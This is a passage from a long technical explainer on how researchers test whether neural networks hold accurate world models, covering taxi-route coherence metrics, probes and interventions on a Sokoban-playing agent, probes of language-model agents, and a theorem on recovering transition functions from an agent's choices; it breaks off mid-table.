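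Two players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for n discs, until the board is full. The only illegal move is to drop a disc into a full column. With n = 1,000, each column can hold from 0 to 1,000 discs, so there are 1,001⁷ possible boards. In 1,000⁷ of them, no column is full and every move is legal. A model that ignores the board and always gives each column a probability of 1/7 is therefore certain to make a legal next move on (1,000/1,001)⁷, or 99.3%, of the boards.

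The *Myhill-Nerode theorem*, a result from the 1950s about formal languages, suggests a better test. It implies that for any two different states in an automaton with no redundant states, some continuation is legal from one and illegal from the other. That continuation may be long. Suppose each column of a board holds 1,000 discs, and one board has 10 discs in its first column while another has 11. Dropping 990 more discs into that column is legal only on the first board. If the other columns match, no shorter continuation distinguishes the boards.

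### Compression and distinction on a street with four junctions

Vafa and colleagues turned this idea into two requirements. Under *sequence compression*, two routes to the same state must allow the same continuations. Under *sequence distinction*, routes to different states must allow different continuations, and the differences must match the real map.

A simple example is a street with four junctions, A, B, C and D, from west to east, with two-way traffic between neighbours. A taxi can go east (E) or west (W), except west from A or east from D. B and C allow the same next turns, but EE is legal from B and not from C, because one move east from C reaches the end of the street.

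The routes EW and WE both lead from B back to B. Suppose a network has the correct map but, after the route WE, acts as if the taxi were at C. It then permits E or W as the next turn, and both are legal at B, so a next-turn test misses the error. Longer continuations, of up to three turns in this example, reveal it. The two distinction scores count a continuation only if it stops at the first turn that distinguishes the two routes. For routes to B and C, EE counts, but EEW doesn't, because EE already distinguishes them.

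- **Compression precision.** The network permits EE after the route EW but not after WE. One such conflict is enough to fail, so this pair of routes scores 0. If the network passes with one pair of routes to each of the other junctions, its average is 3/4 = 0.75.
- **Distinction recall.** This is the share of the truly distinguishing continuations that the network also treats as distinguishing. Compare WE, which really ends at B, with a route to C. The only continuation that counts as legal from B but not from C is EE. The network rejects it after both routes, so recall is 0/1 = 0.
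- **Distinction precision.** This is the share of the continuations the network treats as distinguishing that really are. Compare a route to A with WE. The network permits EE only after the route to A, but EE is legal from both A and B, so precision is 0/1 = 0.

Both requirements are necessary. A network that permitted E and W everywhere would score perfectly on compression, because it would allow the same continuations after every route, but its distinction recall would be 0.

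The Manhattan map allows too many continuations to check them all. To test compression, Vafa and colleagues generated 30 continuations after one route and checked whether the network also permitted them after another route to the same state. A continuation counted as permitted if the network gave every turn in it a probability above 0.01. For distinction recall, they searched up to five turns ahead to find the truly distinguishing continuations.

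### Scores for the three networks

| Training routes | Legal next turn | Location probe | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | about 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Noisy shortest paths | about 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | about 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

All three networks did very well by the usual standards. Their top prediction was almost always a legal turn, and a probe could usually identify the taxi's current intersection from their internal activity. Between 96% and 99% of the routes they generated for new pairs of intersections were valid, and 97% of the shortest-path network's routes were the shortest possible. But the shortest-path network passed the compression test only a tenth of the time.

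The random-walk network did much better, especially at distinction. Its compression score was 100% when Vafa and colleagues checked only the next turn but 50% when they checked full continuations, so the length of the continuation matters. In MIT's *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn’t have a coherent understanding*, a news article about the study, Vafa explains the advantage of random data with the board game Othello. Random players make bad moves that champions would avoid, so their games include more of the moves the rules allow.

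The shortest-path network may also score low because its training routes never include legal but unnecessary turns, so it learns to give them a very low probability. The test then counts these turns as ones the network predicts are impossible. Like the robot that walks past an unlocked door, the network may avoid an action for reasons other than a prediction that it will fail. This problem is smaller for the random-walk network, whose training routes included all kinds of legal turns.

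### Invented streets and forced detours

To visualise the errors, Vafa and colleagues had each network generate routes between 6,400 random pairs of intersections and drew a map from each network's routes. Their algorithm used real streets wherever possible. When a route took a turn that doesn't exist, the algorithm added a street that let the route continue for as long as possible. Even the random-walk network's map had streets labelled north-west that ran east, and others that would need flyovers.

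For comparison, the researchers randomly changed turns in valid routes at the same error rate as the network. The map from these routes was much closer to the real one, which suggests that the network's mistakes weren't isolated. But this doesn't prove that the network had a wrong map, because a network that lost its place on a correct map could also make a series of related mistakes.

The detour test measured the practical effect of the incoherent map. At each turn, with a fixed probability, the researchers replaced the network's choice with another legal turn that still left a route to the destination. The replacement was either chosen at random (random detours) or was the legal turn the network had ranked lowest (adversarial detours). The table gives the share of routes that were still valid.

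| Training routes | Type of detour | 0% | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | Random | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Noisy shortest paths | Random | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Random walks | Random | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |
| Shortest paths | Adversarial | 99% | 66% | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| Noisy shortest paths | Adversarial | 96% | 64% | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| Random walks | Adversarial | 99% | 100% | 100% | 93% | 51% |

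The average shortest-path training route has about 38 turns. With a 1% chance of a detour at each turn, about a third of such routes would have at least one, which is close to the share that failed. A single detour was apparently enough to ruin most of the shortest-path network's affected routes. The random-walk network coped with random detours at half of all turns, so the MIT article overstates the problem for that network when it reports that detours caused all the navigation models to fail.

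### A correct map and a lost taxi

In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined the random-walk network's internal activity and concluded that its map was largely correct. For 99.6% of the intersections they tested, they could identify the taxi's location from this activity at least 90% of the time. They could also identify, with 89% accuracy, which intersection each legal turn would lead to, including turns the taxi didn't take. When they changed the encoded location, the network usually chose a turn that suited the new location, so it was using the encoded location to choose turns.

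They found that the network's illegal turns mostly happened when it encoded the wrong location. The network represents thousands of intersections as overlapping patterns of activity. If the signal for the true location weakens, the pattern for another intersection can become stronger, and the network may then choose a turn that is legal only there. Most of these errors don't immediately cause an illegal turn, because intersections with similar patterns tend to have the same legal turns. In the four-junction example, mistaking B for C doesn't make the next turn illegal, because both junctions allow the same turns. A next-turn test therefore misses most of these errors.

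The map-drawing test made such errors more likely. Its origins and destinations were typically 32 moves apart, compared with 9 in the training data. Beckmann and colleagues looked at positions where the taxi had made at least 60 moves and was still at least 20 moves from its destination. These made up 0.1% of positions in ordinary routes and 5.4% in the test, but accounted for 57% of the routes that ended in an illegal turn. Repeated detours also led the taxi into these unfamiliar positions.

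The compression test had a similar problem. Beckmann's group examined 146 pairs of routes that led to the same intersection, and the network encoded the correct location at the end of both routes in every pair. But 94 pairs failed the test because the network stopped encoding the correct location later, during the continuation. When the researchers moved the destination farther away without changing the initial routes, the compression score fell from 0.98 to 0.17. A low score therefore doesn't show that the network encoded the two routes as ending in different places.

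To further check their explanation, the researchers strengthened the signal for the correct location after each move. Compression rose from 0.52 to 0.69, and success with a 75% rate of adversarial detours rose from 63% to 72%. These gains support the explanation, although the scores were still well short of perfect.

These are mostly errors in estimating the current state rather than in predicting what an action will do. But the network never sees the streets and has to work out its location from the origin and the turns so far, so losing track of where it is is also a failure to chain predictions correctly over a long route. More training on long journeys might fix this even if the map needs no correction.

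The original criticism is better supported for the two networks trained on shortest paths. Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify only 13% of intersections in the shortest-path network and 17% in the noisy one. They could read the destination of a turn correctly only 24% and 12% of the time, respectively. Both networks still encoded the general direction of the goal, which may help explain how they found good routes without an accurate map.

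### What the scores depend on

The compression score is strict because a pair of routes fails if even one of its 30 continuations conflicts. If each continuation had an independent 2.3% chance of a conflict, a pair would pass with probability 0.977³⁰, or about 0.50, which is the random-walk network's score. The real conflicts probably cluster in certain pairs, but the example shows that a network can score 0.50 even when far fewer than half of all continuations conflict.

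The scores also depend on the probability at which a turn counts as permitted. A high threshold can exclude legal turns that the network considers unlikely, while a very low one can admit illegal turns. For the random-walk network, Vafa and colleagues found:

| Threshold | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.16 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.46 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
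| 0.0001 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| 0.000001 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.11 |

They conclude that the network's map is incoherent at every threshold, because none gives perfect scores on all three measures. But the scores at 0.0001 look like much weaker evidence of incoherence than those at 0.01, the threshold they used for their main results. Other rules for which turns count as permitted, such as accepting only the network's few most likely turns, also changed the scores, though the random-walk network remained the best overall.

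A more basic limitation, which Vafa and colleagues acknowledge, is that the tester needs a known finite automaton to determine which routes reach the same state and which continuations are legal. The method works for street maps, board games and some logic puzzles. It doesn't apply directly to a robot whose actions have uncertain results, or to an environment whose rules the tester doesn't know.

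A network can score very well where the automaton is known. A transformer trained on random Othello games had a compression precision of 0.98 and a distinction recall of 1.00. One trained on championship games scored 0.00 and 0.27 on the same measures. With random detours at 1% of moves, only 66% of its games were valid. The network trained on random games produced valid games at least 96% of the time, even with detours at half of all moves.

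### Testing how a network learns a new task

The taxi tests examine a network on the task it was trained for. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) instead tests how networks learn a new task from a few examples. With so little data, a network has to guess the remaining answers, and its guesses show which situations it tends to treat as alike. That tendency is its *inductive bias*, and the researchers call their test an *inductive-bias probe*.

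On the four-junction street, a tester could give each junction a random label, 0 or 1. The tester would train the network further on a few routes, each with the label of the junction where it ends, and then ask for the labels of other routes. After many repetitions with new random labels, the tester would calculate two scores:

- *R-IB* measures how often the network gives the same label to routes that end in the same state.
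- *D-IB* measures how often it gives different labels to routes that end in different states.

These are the counterparts of compression and distinction. In the published scores, 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than an uninformative model.

Vafa and colleagues tried this on a line of five positions, much like the four-junction street. Every network's top prediction was a legal move 100% of the time, but the transformer scored only 0.48 on R-IB and 0.68 on D-IB. An LSTM, an older type of network that updates a running summary at each step, scored 0.78 and 0.92. In Othello, a transformer trained on games scored 0.70 and 0.62, while one with no previous training scored 0.71 and 0.84. Training on games had not made the transformer more likely to use the board when it learned something new.

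The networks tended to group states by their legal next moves. When the researchers trained an Othello network to output the whole board, it often got the board wrong but the set of legal moves right. Beckmann and colleagues later found a similar grouping in the random-walk taxi network. They argue that a network can group states this way and still have a correct map, since theirs also distinguished individual intersections.

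Vafa's group also trained a transformer on simulated planetary orbits. It predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999. The group then trained it further to predict the gravitational force on each planet and searched for a formula that fitted its predictions. They found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was Newton's law. One formula left out distance and made the force depend only on a single mass, through a cosine of a cosine.

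A network can therefore predict what happens next very accurately without being able to apply the underlying rules to a related question. However, a poor score on an inductive-bias probe doesn't show that the original predictions were wrong. The score also depends on how the network changes during the extra training. Vafa and colleagues didn't run this probe on the taxi networks, so its results can't establish whether those networks' maps are correct.

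### Training for a more consistent map

Other researchers have used the taxi data to test new training methods. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer to predict the next turn and also to predict its own next latent state from its current latent state and that turn. They wanted the network to summarise its history in a form it could update consistently.

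The models trained on the random-walk data for six passes instead of one. The new method, NextLat, had a compression score of 0.71, compared with 0.65 for ordinary training. With random detours at 75% of turns, 95% of NextLat's routes were valid, compared with 85% for ordinary training. A method that predicts several future turns at once did as well as NextLat on detours but scored 0.64 on compression.

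The ordinarily trained network in this comparison already did better than the original one, which scored 0.50 on compression and 74% on the same detour test. Longer training may account for much of that improvement. When Beckmann and colleagues compared two smaller networks, NextLat improved compression only from 0.52 to 0.56 and detour success from 77.5% to 78.5%. NextLat made a clearer difference to how well they could read the result of each turn from the network's activity, which rose from 82% to 95%.

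In *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) used the harder shortest-path data to train networks to predict up to eight turns ahead and to match the latent states they would have after the intervening turns. Compression precision rose from 0.108 to 0.143, and the share of valid routes with a 1% detour rate rose from 69% to 73%. But distinction precision fell from 0.36 to 0.29, and distinction recall stayed at about 0.20.

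So far, the choice of training routes has mattered more than the choice of training method. Even with Zhong's method, the network trained on shortest paths scored far below the 0.50 for compression that Vafa and colleagues got with ordinary training on random walks. That comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the random-walk network was larger and had far more training data. But Beckmann and colleagues also found much better internal maps in all the random-walk networks they tested, including smaller ones, and concluded that data was probably the most important factor.

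## The Sokoban agent: reading predicted effects from inside a network

Reading locations from the taxi networks' internal activity helped Beckmann and colleagues judge the networks' maps. The same method can show what a game-playing agent expects its moves to do, even if the agent has no separate world model and never outputs a prediction. Researchers have used it extensively on agents that play Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle.

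The player moves up, down, left or right on a small grid with walls, and must push every box onto a target. Walking into a box pushes it one square further if that square is free. The player can't pull, so a box in a corner stays there, and one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. Playing well therefore requires predicting the effects of a push many moves ahead.

Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced the agent's network, the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM or DRC, in 2019. Its memory, the *cell state*, has the same layout as the board. Most studies use a version with three layers, each of which holds 32 numbers for every square. In one round of computation, called a *tick*, each layer updates the numbers for a square using those of neighbouring squares. The network runs three ticks before each move.

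Training is *model-free*, meaning the network learns from rewards which moves to make, and no part of it has to predict the next board. But the agent plays better if it has time to compute before its first move. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, cite a 4.7% improvement in the share of levels solved when the network processes the first board ten times. Planning could explain this improvement, but extra computation could also help for other reasons.

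### The present board and future boards

Othello-GPT, a transformer trained only on lists of Othello moves, is the best-known precedent. Probes could still read the current board position from its internal activity. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) cites it as evidence that networks trained to predict sequences can form representations of the world that produces those sequences.

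Decoding the present board from a network doesn't show that the network predicts what moves will do. An Othello move flips the opponent's discs that it traps, so the network has to compute which discs each listed move flipped. Decoding the board is therefore evidence that the network has learned something about the effects of moves, but only of moves already made. Predicting a legal next move requires the current position, not the position that the move would produce.

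Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, therefore looked for facts about the future. They trained a DRC agent on 8 × 8 boards with four boxes and asked two questions about every square:

- Will the agent step onto this square again, and if so, in which direction will it next do so?
- Will a box leave this square again, and if so, in which direction will the agent next push it?

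Each question has five possible answers: up, down, left, right and never. The correct answer depends on what the agent goes on to do, so the researchers could fill it in only after the episode ended. Of the two questions, the box question is closer to a predicted effect because it concerns what happens to the environment as well as where the agent goes.

### What the probes could read

The smallest probes used only the 32 numbers for one square in one layer. With five possible answers, such a probe has 160 adjustable weights, too few to solve a Sokoban puzzle by itself. Bush and colleagues trained the probes on 3,000 episodes and tested them on 1,000 others. For comparison, they trained the same kind of probe on the raw board.

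Accuracy would have been misleading, since the answer for most squares is "never". The researchers used the *F1 score*, which combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R) and is low if either is low. They averaged it over the five answers, so "left" counts as much as "never". For box pushes, the single-square probe of the raw board predicted "never" almost everywhere and was right on 93% of those squares. But it identified none of the pushes up, down or left, and its average F1 was 0.25.

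| What the probe could see | Agent's steps | Box pushes |
|---|---|---|
| Raw board, one square | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| Layer 1, one square | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| Layer 2, one square | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Layer 3, one square | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Raw board, 3 × 3 squares | 0.46 | 0.52 |
| Layer 3, 3 × 3 squares | 0.90 | 0.94 |

The single-square comparison is somewhat unfair because one square of the raw board shows only what is on that square, while the network's numbers for the same square already contain information from elsewhere. The 3 × 3 comparison is fairer, and the gap is still large. However, the raw-board probe is linear, so it can only add up weighted inputs. A more powerful predictor could do much better from the board alone, so the scores don't prove that the agent uses what the probes read.

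The probes also helped rule out the possibility that the agent stores its plan as a list of moves, such as "left, left, up, right". Bush's group trained probes on the whole cell state to predict the agent's move one to ten steps ahead, and these did only slightly better than probes of the raw board. The agent apparently stores its plan as directions attached to squares, which don't always determine the order of the moves.

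### How the plan forms

The decoded answers, drawn as arrows on the board, usually form connected paths from boxes to targets. The researchers decoded them after each tick and saw the paths grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, often with several paths growing at once. When they made the agent wait five steps before its first move, which gave it 15 extra ticks, the arrows became steadily better predictions of what it later did.

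Some paths changed in ways that suggest the network was computing the consequences of pushing boxes. In one level, the arrows first led a box down a short corridor. Pushing it there would have blocked the agent's way to another box, and within a few ticks the arrows showed a longer route around the corridor. In other levels, the arrows led two boxes to the same target until the network redirected one of them.

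Bush and colleagues also designed levels where the obvious first push is a mistake. A box stands beside a target at the entrance to a corridor, and another box and target lie at the far end. Pushing the first box onto its target permanently blocks the corridor. The agent solved at least half of the levels without waiting when the corridor was two squares long, but needed three waiting steps to do so when it was 14 squares long. This is consistent with a search that works backward from the far end and needs more ticks when the corridor is longer.

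The agent sometimes missed changes in its surroundings. When the researchers added a wall across a planned route, the arrows soon led around it in all five published examples. When they removed a wall to open a shorter route, the arrows changed in three examples but stayed on the old route in the other two. We can't estimate an error rate from these examples.

### Changing the plan to change the behaviour

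Bush's group changed these arrows to find out whether the agent used them. For each answer, a trained probe has a set of 32 weights, one for each of a square's 32 numbers. Adding the weights for "right" to a square's numbers makes the network encode that a box will leave that square to the right.

The researchers built 400 levels that offered the agent a short and a long route. In 200 of them the routes were for walking to the boxes, and in the other 200 they were for pushing a box. Without intervention, the agent took the short route. The researchers then added the weights for "never" along the short route and the weights for an arrow at the start of the long one. An intervention succeeded only if the agent solved the level by the long route. As a control, they repeated the procedure with random weights of similar size.

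| Layer changed | Agent's route, probe weights | Agent's route, random weights | Box's route, probe weights | Box's route, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 34% | 56% | 32% |
| 2 | 90% | 30% | 73% | 31% |
| 3 | 99% | 28% | 81% | 4% |

The effects of the random weights varied widely, especially on the agent's own route, which shows why the control was needed. The probe weights did much better in every layer. In another 200 corridor levels, the agent solved none without waiting, but interventions that added the right arrows helped it play well and solve levels it would otherwise have failed.

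These results show that the arrows influence behaviour, but not that they are accurate or even that they are purely predictions. "A box will leave this square to the right" combines what the agent will do with what will happen when it does. In a person, we might call the first an intention and the second an expectation. Intervening on the arrow changes both together.

### The rule inside the network

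The network's weights provide evidence that it has learned the effects of moves. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) found in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* that a similar agent's internal plan predicts its actions about 50 steps ahead, and that the agent sometimes walks in circles at the start of a level, which gives it more time to compute.

In the 2025 study, Taufeeque and colleagues examined the network's 96 *channels*. A channel is one of the 32 numbers that a layer holds for each square, taken across the whole board. They identified 59 *path channels*, most of which stand for a direction of movement. If a "right" channel for boxes is strongly active at a square, a box on that square will probably move right. A tester can read such a channel directly, without training a probe.

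When the researchers erased the memory that the path channels carry from one step to the next, the share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. Erasing the memory of the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%. Since there are more path channels, the researchers also erased the memory of a random 37 of them, and the share still fell by 41.3%.

The network extends a path using small grids of weights, called *kernels*, that pass activity between neighbouring squares. Activity in a "right" channel spreads to the next square on the right, which is where a box would be after a push to the right. Other kernels pass activity to a channel for a different direction, so the path can turn. At walls and other obstacles, the network adds negative values, which stop the path and can travel back along it, erasing a route that leads nowhere. Taufeeque's group describe these kernels as part of a learned transition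 model. The kernels encode part of Sokoban's transition function, namely where a push takes a box and some of the places where a push is impossible.

This also lets a tester find some errors without watching the agent play. If the activity spread through a wall, for example, the network would be encoding an impossible push. But the kernels don't capture all the rules. To push a box, the agent has to stand on the side opposite the direction of the push, and Bush's agent sometimes began with routes that broke this rule and dropped them later.

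The strength of a channel's activity also doesn't give the probability that a push will work. Taufeeque and colleagues compare it to a value because it helps the network choose between routes, though it doesn't seem to account for the extra steps in a longer one. The agent tends to take the shorter of two routes because that route connects to the target first. It would therefore make little sense to test this activity for calibration as if it were a stated probability.

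The study also found that a probe can predict well even if it includes channels that only correlate with the plan. Changing the agent-movement channels directly made the agent take a different move in 53% of cases, compared with 21% for changes based on a probe's weights. For boxes, the figures were 86% and 83%. Most of the detailed analysis covers one trained network, although the main structures also appeared in four others.

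### Turning a probe into an accuracy test

Bush and colleagues wanted to know whether the agent plans. To measure how often its predictions are correct, a tester could proceed as follows:

1. Choose a fact about the result of the agent's actions that the game can later confirm, such as whether a box will leave a certain square to the right.
2. Train a probe for this fact on one set of levels, then stop adjusting it.
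3. On new levels, decode the fact after the last tick before the agent moves.
4. Let the agent act, and compare the decoded answer with what happened.

A mismatch at the last step may mean that the agent predicted wrongly or that the probe misread a correct prediction. Suppose the agent predicts a yes-or-no fact correctly 90% of the time, the probe reads its predictions correctly 90% of the time, and the two kinds of error are independent. The decoded answer matches reality if both are right (0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81) or if both are wrong (0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01), since misreading a wrong yes-or-no prediction gives the right answer. That makes 82% matches and 18% mismatches, and half of the mismatches occur because the probe misread a correct prediction.

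In general, if a is the agent's accuracy and p is the probe's,

match rate = p × a + (1 − p) × (1 − a).

The tester could calculate the agent's accuracy from the match rate if they knew p, the rate at which the probe agrees with the agent's own prediction. But they can't measure p, because they can't see that prediction. The 82% match rate could come from a perfect probe and an agent that is right 82% of the time, or from a perfect agent whose predictions the probe reads correctly 82% of the time.

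The errors may not be independent either. Testers usually train probes on what actually happened, as Bush's group did. Suppose an agent always encodes that a box will fit through a certain kind of gap, when in fact the box never fits. A probe trained on real outcomes may learn to read that encoding as "won't fit", which would hide the agent's mistake. Training the probe on simple levels, where the agent rarely errs, and testing it on harder ones reduces this risk. Reading a path channel directly requires no trained probe, though the researchers may still have mislabelled the channel.

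Bush and colleagues often found mistakes in the decoded plans, more of them in the agent's own steps than in the box pushes, but the agent nearly always fixed them in later moves. They suspect that many of these mistakes were routes the network was still evaluating. A tester who treated each early arrow as a firm prediction would count errors for pushes the agent never tried.

An agent may also abandon a workable route for a better one. The decoded push then never happens, but this doesn't show that the agent was wrong about what the push would do. Because Sokoban is deterministic, a tester can check the prediction by making the abandoned push in a copy of the game, much as He and colleagues replayed MuZero's action sequences.

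### When a decoded fact is the network's own prediction

Even a probe that reads a fact well leaves open whether the network itself predicts it. The philosopher Jacqueline Harding proposed three criteria for such claims in 2023:

- **Information.** The internal activity carries information about the fact.
- **Use.** The system uses this information to perform its task.
- **Misrepresentation.** It is possible for the activity to represent the fact wrongly.

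The probe scores are evidence that the Sokoban arrows meet the first criterion, and the interventions are evidence that they meet the second. For the third, a tester needs a case in which the activity plays its usual role but has the wrong content. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) gives the example of a small network that classifies whether two faces show the same expression. If the part of the network that normally signals sameness does so when the expressions differ, it is natural to say that it misrepresents them, which may explain the network's wrong final answer.

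The closest equivalent in Sokoban is the level with the added wall. For a short time after the wall appears, the arrows still lead through it, so the activity that usually guides a box to its target now indicates a push that can't happen. This is better evidence of misrepresentation than a route the network drops after a tick or two, because that route might have been only a candidate.

Harding's third criterion is disputed. *Representation in large language models* (2025) accepts an almost identical information condition but leaves out misrepresentation. It argues that representing something rightly or wrongly doesn't by itself explain success or failure. An agent could predict the effect of every push correctly and still lose because it chose the wrong pushes. That may be a good reason to omit the criterion from a general definition, but an accuracy test needs it, because there would be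 nothing to score if no network activity could count as a false prediction.

Herrmann and Levinstein (*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, 2024) propose four standards for calling something inside a language model a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. They argue that any one of these alone has limitations. In Sokoban, coherence might require that the arrows fit together, so that two boxes don't end on one target. Uniformity might require that the same pattern of activity mean the same thing on every square. The single-square probes offer some support for uniformity, because they use the same weights for every square.

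A tester can justifiably call an internal state a prediction about boxes only if the state is reliably connected to where boxes go. The test therefore requires some accuracy, even though it is meant to measure accuracy. The state must be right often enough in ordinary cases for an error in an unusual case to count as a wrong prediction about where boxes go.

### Predicting the agent from its plan

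An observer might want to know what an agent will do, whether or not the agent's own predictions are correct. In *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024) compared two ways to find out. They trained four kinds of agent on Sokoban: MuZero; Thinker, which learns how to plan with a world model; a DRC agent; and IMPALA, which shows no sign of planning. A separate network then predicted each agent's next five moves, and a prediction counted as correct only if all five moves were right.

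For MuZero, this predictor was right 40% of the time when it saw only the current board and move, and 87% when it also saw the line of play MuZero's search had visited most. Thinker's plans gave a similar improvement. The internal activity of the DRC and IMPALA agents helped only moderately. For the DRC agent, Chung and colleagues couldn't tell whether the activity contained a plan or was just a convenient summary of the board. Bush's later interventions suggest that it contains a plan, though not as a list of the next five moves.

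The predictor also had to predict whether the agent would step on a randomly chosen blue square within five moves. The square had no effect on the reward, and the internal activity of the DRC and IMPALA agents didn't improve the predictions. Chung and colleagues think these agents may ignore the square, in which case a probe would have no prediction to recover.

The other method was simulation. The researchers trained a world model alongside the DRC and IMPALA agents, placed a copy of each agent in it, and watched what the copy did over five moves. This worked even better than reading MuZero's or Thinker's plans, because the world model closely matched the real game.

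They then made accurate modelling harder by shrinking the world model, making a quarter of the agent's actions fail at random, or showing the agent's position slightly wrongly. For predicting actions, the plans generally lost less accuracy than the simulations. For the blue square, neither method was consistently better. Each condition used only one trained agent of each kind, and all the experiments were in Sokoban.

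The difference in robustness makes sense because an agent with a poor world model still tends to follow the plan it made with that model, while a copy of the agent placed in the same model may meet strange boards and behave unlike the original. In one example, the shrunken model predicted that a box would pass through a wall. An observer could use a plan based on this prediction to correctly infer that the agent is about to push the box at the wall. An agent's plan can therefore be an excellent guide to its behaviour even when it is wrong about the result.

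### Probing language-model agents

Recent studies of language-model agents have often probed for the next action instead of the next state. *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) studied models that write out their reasoning before deciding whether to call an outside tool. Probes could identify the decision with over 90% accuracy before the model began writing its reasoning, and changing the model's internal activity could change the decision. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) decoded which of four possible moves GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, would make next. Accuracy was 41.5% before the model reasoned and 66.5% afterwards, compared with 25% by chance. Neither result shows what effects the models predicted their actions would have.

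High probe scores can also come from the wording of the task. *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) used probes to predict whether an agent would act on a request or ask for clarification. The probes separated the two cases almost perfectly in every model family tested. But for the Qwen models, a predictor that used only features of the prompt did nearly as well, scoring 0.93 to 0.99, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The study therefore bases its conclusions on interventions rather than the probes.

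Even a correct internal belief may not determine the agent's actions. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) distinguishes an agent's belief about the current state, its preferences among outcomes and the mechanism that turns these into an action. It reports evidence from a grid world with known rules that information can be present in a model without determining the chosen move. An agent might therefore make a bad move even when every reading from a probe of its activity is correct.

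Emami, Qiang and Graf (2026), in *A Close Look At World Model Recovery in Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners*, come closer to reading expected next states from inside a network. They trained versions of Gemma 2, a Google language model with nine billion parameters, to write complete plans from a starting state and a goal. In most versions, the text never states what is true after each action, so if a plan picks up a block and puts it down elsewhere, the model has to infer that the block has moved. They stopped each plan at a random step and probed the model's activity for facts about the state at that point. They also appended each possible next action, valid or not, and probed for whether it was allowed.

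The probes could decode whether an action was valid and some, but not all, facts about the state. In some models, the internal activity separated valid from invalid actions even though the probabilities the model assigned to them didn't, so a test based on output alone would have underestimated those models. Training on random sequences of actions generally gave better results than training on efficient plans, as it did for the taxi networks.

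Emami and colleagues analysed only plans in which every action was valid and discarded the few others. That suits a study of whether the models had learned the rules at all. To find out how often a wrong prediction causes a plan to fail, a tester would also have to probe the discarded plans and check what the model had encoded just before the first impossible action.

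## Recovering a world model from an agent's choices between goals

A tester who can't see a network's internal activity can still give the agent goals and watch what it chooses. A single choice, such as the robot walking past an unlocked door, has many possible explanations, but a well-designed series of choices can reveal much more. Richens, Everitt and Abel (2025) prove in *General agents need world models* that if an agent is good enough at a wide enough range of goals, a tester can recover the environment's transition function from the agent's choices, to within a known error.

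The idea behind this result goes back to the good regulator theorem, which Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published in 1970. People often take the theorem to mean that anything that controls a system well must contain a model of it. Richens and colleagues argue that it shows only that, under strong assumptions, a controller that keeps its environment as predictable as possible always responds to the same state with the same action. By that standard, a machine that did the same thing in every state would count as having a model.

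### Goals made of sub-goals

The 2025 theorem covers environments with a finite number of states, at least two actions and a transition function that never changes. The agent sees the whole current state and can reach any state from any other. This last condition excludes Sokoban, where a box pushed into a corner stays there. The agent's policy is deterministic, but its choices can depend on the goal and on everything that has happened so far.

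The agent receives goals instead of rewards. A sub-goal is to reach a certain state or take a certain action, either now, at the next step or eventually. A full goal consists of one or more ordered lists of sub-goals, and the agent succeeds if it completes any one of the lists. For example, a cleaning robot might have to clean the kitchen and the living room in either order and then return to its charger. This goal has two lists of three sub-goals each. A goal's *depth*, n, is the length of its longest list, so here n = 3.

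The *failure rate*, δ, measures how far the agent falls short of the best possible policy. If the best policy would achieve a goal with probability 0.8, an agent with a failure rate of 0.1 must achieve it with probability at least 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. The theorem assumes the agent meets this standard for every goal up to depth n.

Let P be the true probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state, and let P̂ be the estimate that a tester obtains from the agent's choices. Then

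|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For P = 0.5, a failure rate of δ = 0.1 and a depth of n = 51, the error is at most about 0.105. Raising the depth to 201 halves this limit to 0.053. The failure rate has less effect. Raising δ to 0.5 at depth 51 increases the limit to 0.141.

This result is compatible with the finding by Grimm et al. that a model can ignore the clouds in a video game and still give perfect values, because that finding applies to an agent that only has to maximise the score. An agent that must also be good at goals about the clouds has to know how they move.

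### Finding the switching point

Suppose a push opens a closed door with probability 0.8, and a tester wants to find out what probability the robot acts on. The tester offers it a goal that it can achieve in two ways:

- Turn left first, then push the closed door ten times and have it open *at most k* times.
- Turn right first, then push the closed door ten times and have it open *more than k* times.

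The robot closes the door after each success, and there is no time limit. Once it has made its first turn, its chances therefore depend only on P and k, as long as it carries out the pushes properly. If k is 0, turning right is almost certain to succeed, and if k is 10, turning left is certain to. As k increases from 0 to 10, the robot should at some point switch from choosing right to choosing left.

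| k | Chance of at most k openings | Chance of more than k openings | Choice of a robot that acts on 0.8 | Choice of a robot that acts on 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.6% | 99.4% | Right | Right |
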